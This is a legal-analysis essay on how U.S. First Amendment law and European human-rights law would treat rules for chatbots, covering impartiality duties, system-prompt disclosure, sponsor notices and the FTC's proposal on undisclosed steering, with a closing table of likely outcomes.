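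The operator has a stronger claim that a chatbot's answers are its own speech when it has steered them. The ACLU compares OpenAI's Model Spec to a social network's moderation rules, since both contain judgements about which kinds of speech to promote. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite a 2014 case against Baidu, the Chinese search engine. Pro-democracy activists in New York alleged that Baidu left their writings out of its American results to please the Chinese government. The judge dismissed the suit, holding that even if the allegation was true, Baidu's choice of results was a protected editorial judgement.

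The more deliberately an operator steers a chatbot, the stronger its claim to free-speech protection, which is awkward for regulators. An instruction to oppose higher taxes expresses the operator's opinion, while a court case that the chatbot invents by accident expresses nobody's. The operator keeps its claim even if it hides the instruction. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax.

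Some uses of AI are not speech. The ACLU says that using a model to reject job applicants or set credit terms is conduct, which the state can regulate as it would a human manager's decisions. A bank's assistant is an intermediate case. Its answers are speech, but they are mostly about the bank's own services, and American law protects commercial speech less than political speech.

Users have rights of their own, whoever the speaker is. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail, not those of the foreign governments that sent it. Public Knowledge and its partners cite the legal scholar Inyoung Cheong's *Conversational AI and Human-Centered First Amendment* (2026) for the further point that some of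 the expression in a chatbot conversation belongs to the users, who write prompts, add their own material, judge the answers and ask again.

Barthold (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, also argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech and not conduct, partly because of what would follow if it weren't. The government could then decide which answers a chatbot may give, which Barthold thinks would clearly be worse than putting up with infuriating machines. The argument is strong against government control of answers but weaker as a defence of secrecy, because an operator that hides why the information is slanted hardly serves a user's right to receive information.

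Courts are still working out how free speech limits these rules. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a federal case over claims that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University. In Minnesota, xAI is challenging a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. The trial judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had sued so late, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October 2026 a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order doesn't settle whether the images are xAI's speech, the user's or neither's.

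### A radio station, a newspaper and two social networks

If a court does treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech, three Supreme Court cases will largely decide what an impartiality rule can do.

In 1964 WGCB, a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on the journalist Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about the Republican presidential candidate, Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for time to reply, and the FCC ordered the station to provide it even if he didn't pay. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order, along with the Fairness Doctrine behind it. The Court reasoned that because frequencies were scarce, nobody had a constitutional right to a licence, and the public's interest in hearing different views took priority over the station's interest in choosing them.

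Pat Tornillo, the head of a teachers' union, ran for the Florida legislature in 1972. *The Miami Herald* published editorials against him and refused to print his replies, although a Florida law gave candidates that right. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down without mentioning *Red Lion*. The Court reasoned that printing replies takes money and space, so an editor might avoid controversy. Even if a reply cost nothing, the law would still intrude on the editor's job of deciding what goes into the paper. Florida had argued that a few owners now controlled the press and ordinary people could no longer start a rival. The justices took this seriously but didn't think it justified government control.

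*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws that Florida and Texas had passed because they thought social networks were biased against conservatives. The Texas law barred the largest networks from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But a majority also said that Facebook and YouTube engage in protected expression, much like an editor, when they choose and order posts for a main feed under their own content standards. Texas wanted a better balance of views, and the majority said it was not the government's job "to decide what counts as the right balance of private expression".

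The majority did not rule on feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave and apply no standards of the company's own. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners simply ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool determines what counts as hateful.

Some judges may read *Moody* narrowly. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes an August ruling by a federal court in San Jose for protecting a company's decision to block content but not its decision to recommend it. If higher courts accepted that distinction, a chatbot's recommendation of a product or news site might have less protection than its omission of one.

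### Why an impartiality duty would probably fail

Suppose Congress imposed the duty that seemed most workable for chatbots, forbidding the operator of a very popular one to instruct or train it to favour a political side by default. An official would have to read the answers or the instructions to decide whether the operator had broken the law. American courts call such a law content-based and usually apply strict scrutiny. Few laws survive this test, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This law would be at a disadvantage because its purpose is to produce balanced political information, and *Moody* rejects that as a reason for overriding a private company's choices.

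*Tornillo* points to another problem with an impartiality duty. The safest course for an operator might be to have its chatbot decline political questions, just as the Court feared that editors would avoid controversial candidates. Lawmakers could forbid refusals too, but that would compel the company to discuss politics.

The government could reply that a chatbot isn't a newspaper, since no editor reads an answer before it reaches the user, and Barrett's doubt about AI tools seems to apply. That argument has some force for a political lean that emerged during training without anyone wanting it, but much less for a hidden order to oppose higher taxes, which somebody plainly chose to give. The government also can't easily say that the operator merely hosts other people's views, as Texas said of the social networks, because a chatbot's answers don't come from other users.

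To uphold the duty under *Red Lion*, a court would have to accept that powerful models are scarce in the way radio frequencies are. The Supreme Court has already refused to extend that reasoning to cable television and the internet. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) it held that cable lacked the physical limits of the airwaves, and in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) it said that the internet could hardly be called a scarce means of expression. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, but high costs also kept most people from starting a newspaper in Miami in 1972, and the Court still struck down Florida's right-of-reply law for newspapers in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974).

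In *Turner*, the Court eventually let Congress make cable operators carry local stations, partly because the operators controlled the wire into people's homes and partly because the rule didn't depend on what the stations said. By analogy, Congress might be able to make a dominant AI company give rival services access to its platform, but it couldn't use the same argument to make the company's own answers neutral.

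Even *Red Lion* might not allow the government to forbid a station to take a side, since it only let the government add a reply to what the station had broadcast. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), the Court struck down a law that banned editorials on publicly funded stations. So Britain's ban on licence holders airing their own opinions would probably be unconstitutional in the United States, even for television.

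A narrower law could fare better in court. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Court said it did not doubt that states may ban messages intended to mislead people about voting requirements and procedures. A state could therefore probably punish an operator that instructed its chatbot to give people the wrong polling day, but not one that told it to praise voter-ID laws. A ban like Brazil's on voting advice would restrict political speech just before an election, when American courts are least likely to allow it.

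The government has more freedom as a customer. Public Knowledge and its partners, who oppose most federal control of chatbots, accept that the executive order on "woke AI" may well be lawful for models that agencies buy. The government can choose what speech it pays for, but it can't use a contract to control what the supplier tells everyone else.

### Orders from owners and officials

In American law, the editorial freedom in *Tornillo* belongs to the publisher, so rules that protect editors from owners may conflict with it, even though they look friendlier to free speech. This conflict arose at the *Santa Barbara News-Press*, where several editors resigned in 2006, accusing the owner, Wendy McCaw, of interfering in the news. Other staff joined a union and campaigned for journalistic independence, and the paper dismissed eight reporters. When the labour board sought their reinstatement,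 a federal appeals court refused to order it in 2010 because doing so risked infringing the owner's right to control the paper's content. In 2012 another appeals court threw out the board's decision against the paper, partly because the employees had mainly been fighting for editorial control, which labour law couldn't give them.

A law that let a chatbot's policy staff ignore the owner's view on taxes would probably fail for the same reason. A law that gave an independent board a veto over political instructions would be hardly more likely to survive a court challenge. The owner could set up such a board voluntarily, as Meta did for its social networks.

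Procedural rules are more likely to survive a free-speech challenge if they don't single out politics. Congress could require a recorded author and a second reviewer for every change to a large chatbot's prompt, whatever the subject. The government could defend this as a security measure, and unauthorised changes at xAI would be good evidence that it is needed. If the rule covered only political instructions, a court would be more likely to see it as supervision of editorial decisions.

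The Supreme Court also upheld a foreign-ownership rule in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), which concerned a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or face a U.S. ban. But the Court relied on the danger of China collecting Americans' data and did not endorse the government's other argument, that China might secretly manipulate what users saw. A similar law about a foreign-owned chatbot would probably also need evidence of a data-collection risk, even if lawmakers cared more about propaganda.

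The First Amendment already limits orders from officials. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the National Rifle Association could sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but they may not use their power to coerce it into suppressing speech. An official who threatened to block an AI company's merger unless its chatbot praised the president would break this rule. Proving a violation is harder, because a company that hopes for government contracts may change its prompt without any threat.

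The government can generally choose its own message when it speaks for itself, so free-speech law doesn't give citizens a right to a neutral government chatbot. Any independence for America.gov would have to come from a statute.

### When the state can make a company disclose something

Forcing a company to say something also restricts its freedom of speech, but courts are more tolerant of rules that require factual information about products. In the leading case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield. His advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that information because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial". Such a requirement must also be reasonably related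 to the state's interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that most disclosure laws survive the *Zauderer* test, but fewer now qualify for it. If a law concerns commercial speech but falls outside *Zauderer*, a court may apply intermediate scrutiny and ask whether the law directly advances a substantial interest without demanding more than necessary. If the speech isn't commercial, the court usually applies strict scrutiny.

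The change began with *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required certain clinics that opposed abortion to display a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply the easier test because the notice wasn't about the clinics' own services and abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

Six years later the social network X used this reasoning against another California law, which required large networks to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked those requirements under strict scrutiny because they made companies give their views on politically fraught subjects. But the judges suggested that a state could require a network to publish its terms of service and existing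 moderation policies.

Courts have also treated disclosures on less political subjects as controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold contrast a 2019 decision that upheld warnings about carrying mobile phones in a pocket with later decisions that rejected cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. They find that judges tend to be more wary of disclosures that make a company criticise its own product or adopt the government's opinion than of those that explain how the product works. By that standard, a law should require companies to disclose what a prompt contains, but not to say whether the chatbot is biased.

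### xAI's challenge to California

The first big test for AI is California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering twelve topics. Most are factual, such as where the data came from and whether the developer bought it. One comes close to steering, because the developer must say whether it cleaned or modified the data and why. xAI sued, arguing that the law compels speech, forces developers to reveal trade secrets and is too vague.

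On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. xAI said California's real aim was to influence Grok's opinions by exposing its data. Bernal replied that the remarks about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from the law's text, and that there is nothing political about wanting to know whether a model was trained on medical research. He accepted that some people might choose a model by its apparent politics, and said they were entitled to do so.

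The ruling favored California, but cautiously. Bernal was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He added that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once there was more evidence on whether the summaries help consumers.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where it wants strict scrutiny. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's reply that the law covers "classic commercial speech". The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, supports California. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should go easier on laws that help accurate information about products reach the public, and that xAI hasn't shown an undue burden. At the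 hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI would endanger other current and future disclosure laws. That could happen if the judges held that information about how a company builds a model isn't commercial speech. They could also rule for xAI on narrower grounds, such as the open-ended list of topics, in which case lawmakers would need to draft more carefully.

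A law on system prompts would be easier to defend than AB 2013 in some ways. The prompt is a definite text, so nobody has to guess what a "high-level summary" means, and it affects the answer a customer receives more directly than training data does. But full publication demands more of a company than a summary does, and the text may include the company's own political judgements. A company could argue that a short notice would inform consumers just as well.

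### Publishing a prompt and confessing an ideology

Public Knowledge and its partners rely on the difference between publishing an existing prompt and writing a new account of the company's ideology. An operator can publish the line "oppose higher taxes" without agreeing with the government or adding a word. Whether the line is in the prompt is a factual question, even if people dispute its effect. If the law instead made the operator announce that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy, the company would have to condemn itself in terms the government chose. The groups compare this to a loyalty oath.

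The distinction fits the cases well. The judges in *X Corp.* objected to requiring new explanations of contested subjects but seemed comfortable with requiring disclosure of existing policies. Under the same distinction, a prompt that mentions abortion or immigration might still count as a factual disclosure, though a court could read *NIFLA* more broadly and decide that the subject makes the disclosure controversial.

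Suppose, however, that a state made every newspaper publish its internal editorial guidelines, including the editor's memos to reporters. Editors would write fewer or vaguer memos, and a hostile governor could search them for reasons to attack the paper. Opening up the editorial process would burden the paper even though the documents already exist and publishing them wouldn't require it to confess to anything.

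The Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Herbert v. Lando* (1979). Anthony Herbert, a former army officer, sued CBS for libel and wanted to ask a producer about decisions made while preparing a programme. The Court allowed the questions because Herbert had to prove what the producer knew. But it said that a law exposing the editorial process "merely to satisfy curiosity", or for a general public interest, would be unconstitutional. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court protected newspapers from a Maryland law that made them publish details of the political advertisements on their websites, even though the details were factual.

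So a state could not rely only on the fact that a prompt already exists. It would also have to show why a chatbot differs from a newspaper, and it has a reasonable case. Anyone can read the whole newspaper and judge its slant, while a chatbot's user sees only one private conversation. A prompt is also part of a working product, more like a setting than a memo, and a customer may rely on the result to dispute a fee or choose a medicine. These points are strongest for the bank that hides the ombudsman and weakest for a chatbot that a political magazine runs for its readers.

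The groups' position has some tension, since they treat an operator's instructions as editorial judgements when the government wants to control them and as product information when the public wants to read them. Both can be true, just as a food company's recipe is its own business but the state can still require a list of ingredients. The groups say only that mandatory publication of prompts "may" survive, which seems about right.

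Requiring a plain statement of aims is the design best suited to catching slants added in training, but it also most resembles the reports in *X Corp.* Lawmakers could reduce this problem by asking for other documents that already exist, such as the instructions a company gives to the people who rate its model's answers. Confidential filing wouldn't necessarily help. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement to write reports about risks to children, even though the state would have kept the reports confidential.

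Courts are more likely to uphold rules that require naming sponsors. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight of the nine justices voted to uphold rules that made political advertisers identify themselves. A law requiring a chatbot to say that a lobby group paid for an answer would probably survive a similar challenge.

### Free-speech objections to the FTC's proposal

The FTC's proposal to treat undisclosed steering as deception faces most of these objections. Jindia and colleagues call it viewpoint discrimination because it would punish answers for the ideology behind them. They also find it too vague because it sets no clear standard for an accurate answer. Companies that can't tell what the rule prohibits will also avoid answers it allows.

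Public Knowledge and its partners call the proposal a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone speaks. They rely on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books but sent distributors lists of "objectionable" ones, followed by visits from the police. The Supreme Court held that such informal pressure could amount to censorship. The comparison is only partly fair, because the FTC hasn't named any chatbots to withdraw and a company can defend itself in court. But the agency has real power over these companies, and it is enforcing a president's stated dislikes.

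The ACLU doubts that the FTC's offer to protect companies that make disclosures solves the problem, because officials would decide afterwards whether a notice was prominent enough. It thinks this would let them police editorial decisions.

These objections don't protect a company that falsely advertises its chatbot as neutral, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. The constitutional risk is lowest when the agency enforces a company's express promises, higher when it polices vague slogans, and highest when it applies its own idea of an undistorted answer.

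### What European law permits

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain as well as the EU's members, protects freedom of expression but allows limits. A restriction needs a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and must be "necessary in a democratic society". The article also explicitly lets states license "broadcasting, television or cinema enterprises", while the American Constitution has no such clause.

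In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights considered how far a government can go in requiring broadcasters to be impartial. NIT was a private television channel with national coverage that supported the Communist Party, then in opposition. Moldovan law required balanced political news. The regulator monitored NIT's bulletins and found that they favoured the party and gave its opponents little chance to respond. After a series of lighter penalties, it revoked the channel's licence in April 2012.

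NIT argued that other channels already supplied other views and that the government wanted to silence it. The Court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, ruled against NIT by 14 votes to 3. It held that a state may require balance within each channel as well as variety between channels, and has some freedom in how it combines the two. The judges looked closely at the safeguards, noting the repeated warnings, the regulator's reasons, the review by national courts, and NIT's freedom to continue online and apply for a new licence after a year. They did not find enough evidence of a political motive.

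An American court would almost certainly have struck down such a penalty for a newspaper or a website. The two systems also differ on print. In *Eker v. Turkey* (2017), the European court accepted an order requiring a newspaper to publish a reply from an association it had criticised, which is close to what the Supreme Court forbade in *Tornillo*.

European governments might not be able to impose broadcasting rules on chatbots. The licensing clause doesn't mention chatbots, so a government would have to defend the rules as necessary. The Court has also given reasons to treat the internet differently from television. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), it upheld, by 9 votes to 8, Britain's refusal to let an animal-rights group advertise on television. The majority stressed television's immediate and powerful effect, and thought online information had less impact because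 people choose what to look at. A government defending a chatbot rule would need evidence that private conversational answers now have a comparable influence, and experiments so far haven't shown this outside the laboratory.

A European impartiality duty would be most likely to survive a free-speech challenge if it covered only the largest chatbots' default political answers, left room for openly partisan services, and relied on an independent regulator whose decisions a company could appeal. It would be much more vulnerable if a minister could shut down a chatbot for criticising the government. In *NIT*, the European Court of Human Rights upheld a severe penalty, but only after the broadcaster had received lesser ones for years.

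European law also protects editorial independence more readily. In *Manole v. Moldova* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found that the state had violated the rights of journalists at the public broadcaster by failing to protect them from political control. The judgment supports legal safeguards for a government information service, although a chatbot has no journalists to bring such a case. The Court might also accept limits on private owners, but it would have to weigh them against the owners' freedom of expression.

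The table gives the likely fate of each rule. The last column marks the questions that no court in either system has decided.

| Rule for chatbots | United States | Europe | No court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the sponsor or owner | Probably survives | Probably survives | How often a chatbot must repeat the notice |
| Publish the existing system prompt | Uncertain, with a fair chance for widely used commercial products | Probably survives, with exceptions for security and trade secrets | Whether a prompt is product information or an editorial document |
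| Describe the company's political aims | Probably fails if the state chooses the contested topics | Probably survives if clear and proportionate | Whether the aims of training count as commercial facts |
| Punish false claims of neutrality | Survives for express claims; doubtful for vague slogans | Probably survives | Whether selling a chatbot implies a promise of undistorted answers |
| Require impartial political answers | Probably fails | Possible for the largest chatbots, but uncertain | Whether the reasoning in *Red Lion* or *NIT* can extend to a chatbot |
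| Stop private owners from dictating answers | Probably fails; neutral record-keeping rules have a better chance | Possible if proportionate | Who holds editorial freedom inside an AI company |
| Stop officials from coercing private operators | The Constitution already forbids it | The Convention already restricts it | When pressure through AI contracts becomes coercion |
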